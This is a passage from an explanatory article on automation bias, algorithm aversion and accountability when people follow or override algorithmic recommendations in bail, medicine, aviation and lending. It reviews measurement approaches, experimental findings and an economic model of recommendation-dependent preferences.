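# How People Follow and Override Algorithmic Advice at Work: Automation Bias, Blame and Accountability

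## What it means to follow or override a recommendation, and how it is measured

Many organisations use software that recommends an action and leave the final decision to a person. For example, a lending system recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer decides. The officer can follow the recommendation or override it, which means making a final decision that goes against it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists who study what drives that choice have found that people sometimes follow advice they had good reason to doubt and sometimes reject advice that would have helped them.

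One example is the Kentucky bail system studied in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer telephones a judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and passes on a risk level from a scoring tool together with any recommendation. Suppose the officer reports a low risk and a recommendation to release the defendant without money bail, then mentions that the defendant has been planning to leave the state. The judge has a few minutes to weigh this conflicting information, and to override the recommendation only has to give a reason, which can be as short as "flight risk".

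Institutions rely heavily on the person who reviews an algorithm's recommendation. Albright notes that humans still normally make the final decision where predictive algorithms are used, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) makes the same point about high-stakes cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the usual reasons: society can hold a human expert responsible in a way it cannot hold an algorithm, it expects someone to audit the output, and laws such as the European AI Act call for human oversight. The reviewer is meant to be a safeguard, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, concluded from cases involving cars, aircraft and missile defence that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors. The number of errors a reviewer prevents depends on which recommendations he or she overrides.

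### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as a defendant missing a court date, while a recommendation is a proposed action. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the data cannot determine. The bail tool in Albright's study gave each case between 0 and 24 points, and the state recommended release without money bail for every score below 14. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted such release in only 32%. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 with the same scores would have matched existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have signalled that the state wanted more money bail.

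Albright arranges decision systems along a spectrum of four settings:

1. People decide with no algorithm.
2. People receive a prediction and decide what to do with it.
3. People receive a prediction and a recommendation, and still decide.
4. A rule based on the algorithm decides.

Strictly speaking, people can override a tool only if they receive a recommendation. A judge who releases someone with a high risk score is overriding a recommendation only if somebody has attached an action to that score. Studies of tools in use tend to compare decisions made with and without an algorithm, whether or not it also recommended an action, so a change in behaviour could come from the new information or from the recommendation. Predictions and recommendations are even harder to separate in diagnostic experiments, because the tool's prediction ("malignant") is also the answer it proposes for the record.

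### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and accountability

Automation bias means relying on automated output instead of checking other available information. Someone can therefore show automation bias and still be right if the tool is right. When the tool is wrong, automation bias can lead to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation or other wrong output. Kahn and colleagues discuss the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI system) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a driver using a car's automated steering fails to brake because no alarm sounds. A count of overrides does not include omission errors, because the system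 made no recommendation to override.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject algorithmic advice that would have improved their decision. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that forecasters often chose a human's forecasts over those of a more accurate statistical model. Seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it, even when they saw it outperform the human, because they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. An override is not in itself a sign of aversion, since the judge who hears about the planned departure may know something that the scoring tool does not take into account.

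Both failings may depend on whether people expect to have to justify their decisions. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews research on accountability, which it defines as the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. People only have to believe that they might be evaluated, even if no evaluation happens. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) describes accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. It also separates process accountability, where others judge how someone reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where others judge how it turned out. A loan officer who overrides a recommended refusal for well-documented reasons would be judged well on process but badly on outcome if the borrower defaulted.

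### What researchers count

The simplest measure is the adherence rate, the share of recommendations that the human decision follows. Laboratory papers such as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) call it the agreement fraction, and *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) uses "adherence level" for a similar measure. Calculating it requires only a log of recommendations and final decisions. But a reviewer who would have reached the same answer without the recommendation still counts as adhering.

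To get round this, experimenters ask people for an answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It makes several further measures possible:

| Measure | Cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | Final decision matches the recommendation | All decisions |
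| Switch fraction | Person moves to the tool's answer | Cases of initial disagreement |
| Over-reliance | Person moves to the tool's wrong answer | Initial disagreements in which the tool was wrong |
| Under-reliance | Person refuses the tool's right answer | Initial disagreements in which the tool was right |

The table's definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance follow *Adjust for Trust* (2025), but usage varies. If the reviewer and the tool both start out wrong and the reviewer stays wrong, that is over-reliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. A newer approach excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. Two papers can therefore report different over-reliance rates for identical behaviour.

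Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to the sentiment of beer reviews. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Per 100 decisions, that is roughly 7 switches to right advice and fewer than 3 to wrong advice. If people keep the answers that the AI confirms, the adherence rate is a little over 75%, although the advice changed only about ten answers. People could have avoided about 14 more errors per 100 decisions by taking the AI's advice. In these tasks, they therefore made far more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, partly because the AI was right 77% of the time.

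Medical researchers often use a narrower count, the negative consultation, in which a person abandons a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 560 aided readings, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 were negative consultations.

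The 38 cases amount to about 7% of the 560 aided readings, within the range of 6 to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The rate among wrong recommendations must be higher, because the 560 readings include many in which the AI was right and no negative consultation could occur. The denominator also matters in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, where people gave up a correct answer in 20% of the cases in which wrong advice opposed it, but in under 3% of all decisions. Some of the 38 switches probably reflect ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice, two weeks apart, may judge it to be on different sides of a threshold even without help.

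For numerical estimates there is also the weight of advice, the share of the distance between one's own estimate and the advice that one travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half of the way toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. In general research on advice, the weight is about 0.3. The experts in the pathology study averaged 0.51 on a version that Rosbach and colleagues adjusted to stay between 0 and 1. Whether the advice seems to have helped can depend on the measure used. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI, but more of their switches across the threshold were wrong than right.

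### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Measures that ignore correctness cannot show whether a reviewer performs well. For example, suppose a tool recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 insurance claims and is right about 900 of them. Two reviewers, A and B, each override 50 recommendations, so each has an adherence rate of 95%. The table compares them with someone who overrides 50 recommendations at random and someone who never overrides.

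| Reviewer | Tool's errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 940 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 850 |
| Picks 50 at random | 5 (on average) | 45 (on average) | 860 (on average) |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Reviewer A increases the number of correct decisions by 40, while reviewer B reduces it by 50, which is slightly worse than overriding at random. With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the tool was wrong, so a reviewer improves on the tool only if more than half of the overrides correct errors. This is difficult when only one recommendation in ten is wrong, since the tool's error rate in the overridden cases must be more than five times its average. Even reviewer A leaves 55 of the tool's 100 errors uncorrected.

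The right number of overrides also depends on the tool's accuracy. If accuracy rose to 99%, the tool would make only 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who still overrode 50 cases would replace at least 40 correct answers with wrong ones, leaving at best 960 correct, compared with 990 for the tool alone. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reports a compatible result for chains of linked decisions, where a person who follows only some of an algorithm's recommendations can do strictly better or strictly worse than either the person or the algorithm would do alone.

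Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect advice is more informative than a single average. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. A single average would have hidden these losses, and it would have varied with the share of wrong answers the experimenters included.

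Even a split of this kind treats all errors as equal. If missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy patient, a radiologist who overrides several correct "all clear" recommendations to catch one tumour may be doing the job well, even though these overrides lower the radiologist's count of correct answers.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often lack both the reviewer's answer before seeing the recommendation and the correct answer. A bail judge hears the recommendation along with the rest of the case, and nobody records what the judge would have decided without it. Releasing a defendant who then disappears is a visible mistake, but when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and keeps the defendant in jail, the defendant has no chance to miss court and, as Albright points out, no one can assess whether the harsher decision was correct.

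## Why people miss errors in automated advice

Automation bias usually begins when someone skips a check. Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves prescriptions using software that recommends a dose for each patient. The software recommends the standard dose for a patient whose blood test that morning shows failing kidneys. The result is one click away in the patient's record, but the pharmacist has forty prescriptions waiting, and after reading the recommendation she turns her attention to the next one. She may never open the blood test, or she may open it, see the abnormal result and give it too little weight, perhaps because she assumes the software has already taken it into account. Either way she approves the wrong dose, which is a commission error. An omission error happens in much the same way, except that she doesn't look for a problem because no alarm appears.

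The remedy depends on whether people overlook evidence that contradicts the automated advice or see it and discount it. A pharmacist who approved a dose without opening the test result needs a reason to open it, while one who read the result and still approved the dose needs a reason to believe it over the software.

### An explanation based on attention

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Researchers had studied automation bias in people using decision aids, and had usually treated it separately from complacency, in which the operator of an automated system such as an autopilot monitors it less closely than the task requires. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend heavily on how people divide their attention.

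In their model, a person's inclination to rely on a system depends on the person's attitude to automation and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. This inclination reduces checking mainly when other tasks compete for attention. The person then looks at the underlying information less often, or looks at it without taking it in. Because the system is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, and each time nothing goes wrong the person becomes a little more inclined to skip the next one. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. If the model is right, people check least when a system has been most reliable, so they are poorly prepared for its rare errors.

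Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. In their model, practice may fail because someone who works with a reliable aid for months mostly practises accepting correct advice.

### The simulated flight experiment

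Much of the early evidence came from aviation. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students completed eight simulated flight trials of just over eight minutes each. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

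The automated aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told students that the aid could fail in both ways. They also said that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so students could have caught every error by checking them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The other group had no instructions to follow, so it has no comparable commission rate.

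On average, students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain these results. However, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A student who obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The experiment therefore shows that people with a useful aid made easily avoidable errors that almost nobody made without it.

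### Overlooked or discounted?

The flight results do not show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid anyway. To find out, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Because they used the contrary evidence sensibly once it was in front of them, Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator probably came from not checking the gauges.

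Weighing the computer's advice against the gauges is much easier in a written scenario than in a real task. The students did not have to operate a joystick, and Skitka told them exactly how reliable each source was. The averages also hid differences between students, some of whom leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

Research on medical images offers more direct evidence about attention. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small 2026 study, researchers recorded where radiologists looked on chest X-rays with and without marks from detection software. The marks affected how soon and for how long the radiologists looked at an abnormality, and how much of the lungs they examined. A misplaced mark could therefore draw a radiologist's attention away from an abnormality, even if the radiologist does not believe the mark. *Source-Dependent Deference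 in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which incorrect prompts led image readers to miss cancers they had found without help.

People sometimes doubt automated advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Someone with only a vague doubt may not override the advice if checking it would take time and they have no better answer.

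### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

With numerical advice, people can also go wrong by moving part of the way towards it. In their study of tumour-cell estimates, Rosbach and colleagues separated automation bias from anchoring, the tendency of a number to draw later estimates towards itself. For automation bias they counted negative consultations, here moves from the correct to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. To measure anchoring, they modelled each aided estimate as a combination of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's:

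aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

In a model that allowed for differences between experts and held each expert's own estimate fixed, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final answer about 4.4 points higher. The experts moved towards inaccurate AI estimates too, though less strongly than towards accurate ones.

The two measures can give different results. An expert who first says 60%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 50% has moved a long way without crossing the threshold. An expert who goes from 27% to 24% has barely moved but has crossed it, and if the first answer was on the correct side, this counts as a negative consultation.

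The experts read half of the images against a ten-second countdown. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 readings in each condition. However, the wrong answers in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the aided readings, the average weight of advice was also higher with the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48. The difference in the size of the errors is only suggestive, because it is based on 19 cases in each condition. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

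Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less. Experts who were more confident in their aided estimates tended to rely on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that being confident while using AI may increase dependence on it, but agreeing with the AI could also plausibly make people more confident in their answers.

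The practice of counting negative consultations and the 6 to 11% range for other medical fields both come from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The review listed likely influences on automation bias, including inexperience, workload, trust in the system and interface design. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which erroneous decision support made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would become about 25%.

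### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in automated advice to make sure they have enough to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

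Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14.0 percentage points. They also named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of the recommendations differed between the groups, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice the average.

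The 14-point gap is difficult to interpret because the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, which presumably raised their scores. Physicians in the other group lacked that help on three cases, even if they rightly ignored the bad advice they were given. The gap could therefore come partly from the loss of good advice and partly from the harm done by bad advice.

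*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with a similar design, 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians received advice with planted errors in three of six cases, but one group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Some of the physicians without the ratings could probably have caught more errors if they had known where to look. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so they also provided new evidence about which answers were wrong.

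Radiology experiments show how much experience matters. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that half contained at least one false alarm, and all the false alarms were real mistakes by commercial software.

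*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw invented AI suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with false alarm |
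|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

In the aneurysm study, the most experienced readers were as likely to dismiss the finding with the AI as without it, whereas in the mammography study even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect in both experiments, but the mammography result supports Parasuraman and Manzey's point that experts are not immune. The aneurysm software also helped the inexperienced readers find all the aneurysms, compared with 69% alone, and cut the average reading time across all nine readers from 179 to 136 seconds.

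People who change their answer after a false alarm may still have checked the advice. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to recommend a follow-up scan for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

### Workload, effort and expertise

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In a randomised experiment it describes, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

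Early research linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, as in the flight simulator. Rosbach and colleagues note that it also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify. Comparing an instruction with a gauge takes a second, but verifying a diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, with some showing more reliance on automation when time is short and others showing less, possibly because accepting the advice saves time in some tasks and ignoring it saves time in others.

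Many studies recruit people who have little reason to check automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers often try to finish as many tasks as possible, so careful checking costs them money. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that belonged to their jobs. A few studies of experts doing their own work did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The radiology results show that experts can still make serious errors on familiar work, but error rates from online panels are a poor guide to error rates in hospitals.

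By contrast, a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, discussed in the nurse-dominated pilot, found low overall reliance on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These percentages are of all trials, not just those with incorrect advice, so they understate how often people followed incorrect advice when they received it. The experiment also covered only commission errors.

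### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Someone who follows advice that is usually right will sometimes follow wrong advice, and this alone does not show bias. Suppose the pharmacist's software is right 95% of the time and checking a recommendation takes two minutes. Checking 100 recommendations would take 200 minutes and catch at most five errors, or one every 40 minutes. This is clearly worthwhile if the errors could kill patients, but if they are trivial, she should spend her time on something else. If she doesn't check and an error gets through, her choice can look foolish in hindsight even if it was sensible when she made it.

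To show automation bias, researchers have to establish that better evidence was available, that the person had reason to think it was better, and that they neglected it even though using it was worth the effort. Counting how often people follow wrong advice is not enough, partly because the errors may not be specific to machine advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate regardless of the label.

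The flight experiment comes close to meeting this standard, because students knew that the gauges were always right, and the gauges were on the same screen. Students with the aid did not do significantly better at the joystick task, and they reported putting in as much effort as the others. These results don't show that they were saving attention for something more valuable, which weakens the defence that obeying the aid was a reasonable way to get a good score when attention was scarce.

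In the pathology and aneurysm studies, people read the same cases with and without AI. This design is good at measuring the harm done by wrong advice, because it shows when a person could reach the right answer alone, but it is a weaker test of whether relying on the advice was unreasonable. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate should normally move towards a second, independent one, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is rational to give the second estimate a weight of about half. The experts in their study came close to this, and their estimates became more accurate on average. A radiologist who moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" after an alarm may also be treating the alarm as evidence.

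In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians evidence against an AI's advice as they worked. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the correct rating for both was 50.

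It is not clear that the physicians should have realized that the labels were misleading. On average, each physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, recovery rates would differ by at least 10 percentage points roughly half the time by chance alone. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on the AI may have been appropriate for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease.

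The second experiment, with 118 physicians, is harder to explain away because this time the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. They left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated for comparison. However, the rating of 68 is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have forgotten to ask how many would have recovered anyway, a mistake they could have made without any AI. The labels explain only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

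Recording what people look at before they decide gives the most direct evidence that they fail to check automated advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 participants who used an automated diagnostic aid to manage faults in a simulated process-control system. They compared the information each participant consulted with the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, one of which was wrong. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. Some who checked too little still avoided the error, so counting only wrong decisions would have understated how often people failed to check.

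## How a recommendation becomes a reference point

People may follow a recommendation even after checking it carefully and concluding that it is probably wrong. A judge who has studied everything in a case may do this because a mistake would do the judge more damage if it went against the advice. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study felt this kind of pressure for legal reasons, and looking at the scan for longer would not have removed it.

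In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) turned this idea into an economic model. Economists usually assume that a recommendation matters only for the information it provides about the case. In this model, it is also a reference point, the action against which people measure how badly their decision turned out. People with these recommendation-dependent preferences count a mistake as a larger loss if they made it against the recommendation.

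### The cost of each mistake

The decision-maker in the model chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a bail judge, detention is the safe action and release the risky one. The judge can make two mistakes. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs c_I, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime costs c_II. The judge and the organisation that designed the tool agree on these costs.

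The model then adds two costs that only the judge feels. Δ_II is the extra cost of a harmful release if the tool recommended detention, and Δ_I is the extra cost of a needless detention if the tool recommended release. Suppose that c_I is 1, c_II is 3, Δ_II is 4 and Δ_I is 0. The judge then faces these costs:

| Mistake | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended detention |
|---|---|---|
| Needless detention | 1 | 1 |
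| Harmful release | 3 | 7 |

Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a release would end badly, after weighing all the evidence, including the recommendation. If there are no extra costs, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × c_II, and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal at a threshold of

p* = c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II)

which is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. The judge releases anyone at or below this level of risk and detains anyone above it.

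If the tool recommends detention, a harmful release costs c_II + Δ_II instead of c_II, and the threshold becomes

threshold after "detain" = c_I ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

which is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. If the tool recommends release, the extra cost falls on needless detention:

threshold after "release" = (c_I + Δ_I) ÷ (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

Because Δ_I is 0 here, this threshold stays at 25%. If Δ_I were 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the judge would release some people he or she would otherwise have detained.

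Suppose a judge hears a recommendation to detain and puts the risk at 20%. Without the extra loss, release has an expected loss of 0.6 and detention 0.8, so the judge overrides the recommendation. With the extra loss, release has an expected loss of 1.4, and the judge detains. The judge has not overlooked or misread anything, and has already given the tool's advice its proper weight in the 20% estimate.

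Because the extra penalty applies only to mistakes, a judge who is certain how a defendant will behave can ignore it, and it matters most when the evidence leaves doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect it to have more effect on people with less experience or less information about the case, and they cite research in social services and healthcare that found similar patterns. That research doesn't settle whether the penalty causes these patterns, since people who know less also have better reasons to believe the advice.

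In a variant of the model, the judge incurs a penalty for every override, including correct ones. If the penalty for overriding a recommendation to detain is 0.5, the threshold again falls from 25% to 12.5%. If the penalty is more than 1, the judge will detain even someone who is certain to cause no trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this a less realistic description of blame, but it fits a workplace that discourages overrides regardless of how the case turns out.

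### What the extra cost does to decisions

McLaughlin and Spiess use an artificial example to show how the extra cost affects the quality of decisions. The judge and the tool each have half of the evidence. The judge sees one number between 0 and 1 and the tool uses another, with every value equally likely. A release ends badly exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The judge never sees the tool's number but is told its recommendation, which is to detain if that number is above 0.5 and to release otherwise.

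Suppose the judge's number is 0.10. Without advice, the judge puts the risk at 10%, because the release ends badly only if the tool's number is at least 0.90. If the tool recommends detention, its number must be between 0.5 and 1, so the risk doubles to 20%. At that risk, a judge who faces no extra penalty still releases the defendant, but one who faces the extra penalty of 4 detains them.

With the costs above, the example gives these results per 1,000 defendants. The expected loss is the average cost per defendant. It includes only c_I and c_II, because the extra cost matters only to the judge.

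| Situation | Needless detentions | Harmful releases | Adherence rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 281 | 31 | – | 0.375 |
| Advice, no extra cost | 141 | 16 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Advice, extra cost of 4 | 166 | 10 | 78% | 0.1953 |
| Advice, extra cost without limit | 195 | 8 | 81% | 0.2188 |

Advice halves the expected loss. The extra penalty of 4 then prevents about 6 harmful releases but causes about 25 more needless detentions. This does more harm than good, since one harmful release is as bad as three needless detentions. But a manager who saw only the adherence rate might be pleased that it had risen from 75% to 78%.

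As the extra penalty grows without limit, the judge stops overriding recommendations to detain. Even then, the expected loss is 0.2188, well below the 0.375 for a judge with no advice. The tool holds half the evidence, and the judge still uses the other half whenever the tool recommends release.

### When advice does more harm than good

In other settings, people would make better decisions without the advice. An extreme case is a tool whose recommendations carry no information. Suppose a judge's own evidence divides 100 defendants into 50 with a 20% risk and 50 with an 80% risk. If a harmful release again counts as 3 and a needless detention as 1, the judge releases the lower-risk group and detains the higher-risk group. On average, this leads to 10 harmful releases (30) and 10 needless detentions (10), for a total loss of 40.

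Now suppose the tool recommends detention for half of each group, chosen at random. A judge who knew this and faced no extra cost would ignore the tool, and the total would remain 40. With the extra cost of 4, the judge detains the 25 lower-risk defendants the tool picked. Of these, 20 would have caused no trouble, so detaining the group adds 20 to the total, while releasing all 25 would have added 15. The total rises to 45, even though the judge knows the tool is useless.

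The designer of this tool could avoid the damage by always recommending release, because Δ_I is 0 and the judge would then decide freely. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if both extra costs are very high and the machine has much less information than the person, every possible rule for making recommendations can be worse than making none. People then stick closely to advice that has little to do with the right answer and make too little use of their own better information. Without the extra costs, a person in the model who understands the advice never does worse for having it. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider withholding some recommendations as a remedy.

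These results depend on the judge and the designer agreeing about how bad each mistake is. If a judge worries too little about needless detention, pressure to follow a tool that recommends release could improve decisions, even though it leads the judge to disregard some of what they know. Whether recommendation-dependent preferences do harm therefore depends partly on what people would have done without the tool.

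### Audits, backlash and loss aversion

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why an error might be worse for the person who makes it if they went against a recommendation. One is that institutions examine such errors more closely. If a patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the recommended procedure can more easily show in a malpractice case that the treatment met accepted medical standards. A manager whose new employee performs badly can more easily explain the choice if the recruitment software recommended the candidate. People who evaluate judges are supposed to assess the reasoning in their written opinions and disregard the outcome, but they may know the outcome, and this can influence their view of the reasoning.

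This scrutiny falls mostly on overrides that choose the riskier option. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. If a manager rejects a recommended candidate who would have done well, nobody sees what the company missed. This is why the example above sets Δ_II at 4 and Δ_I at 0.

One audit of this kind examined US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people it may deport. Its officers use a tool that can recommend detention. According to HSToday, ICE released 11,754 people against the tool's recommendation in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 3% of those the tool had recommended detaining. Homeland Security's inspector general sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them. The sample excluded cases in which officers followed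 a recommendation to detain, even if their reasons were weak.

The other reason is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People judge gains and losses against a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommended action sets it. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain would then compare the outcome with what detention would have brought. The judge would see a gain if the release went well, because it avoided a needless detention, and a loss if it went badly.

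If a person gives losses λ times the weight of gains, the model's extra costs are

Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II

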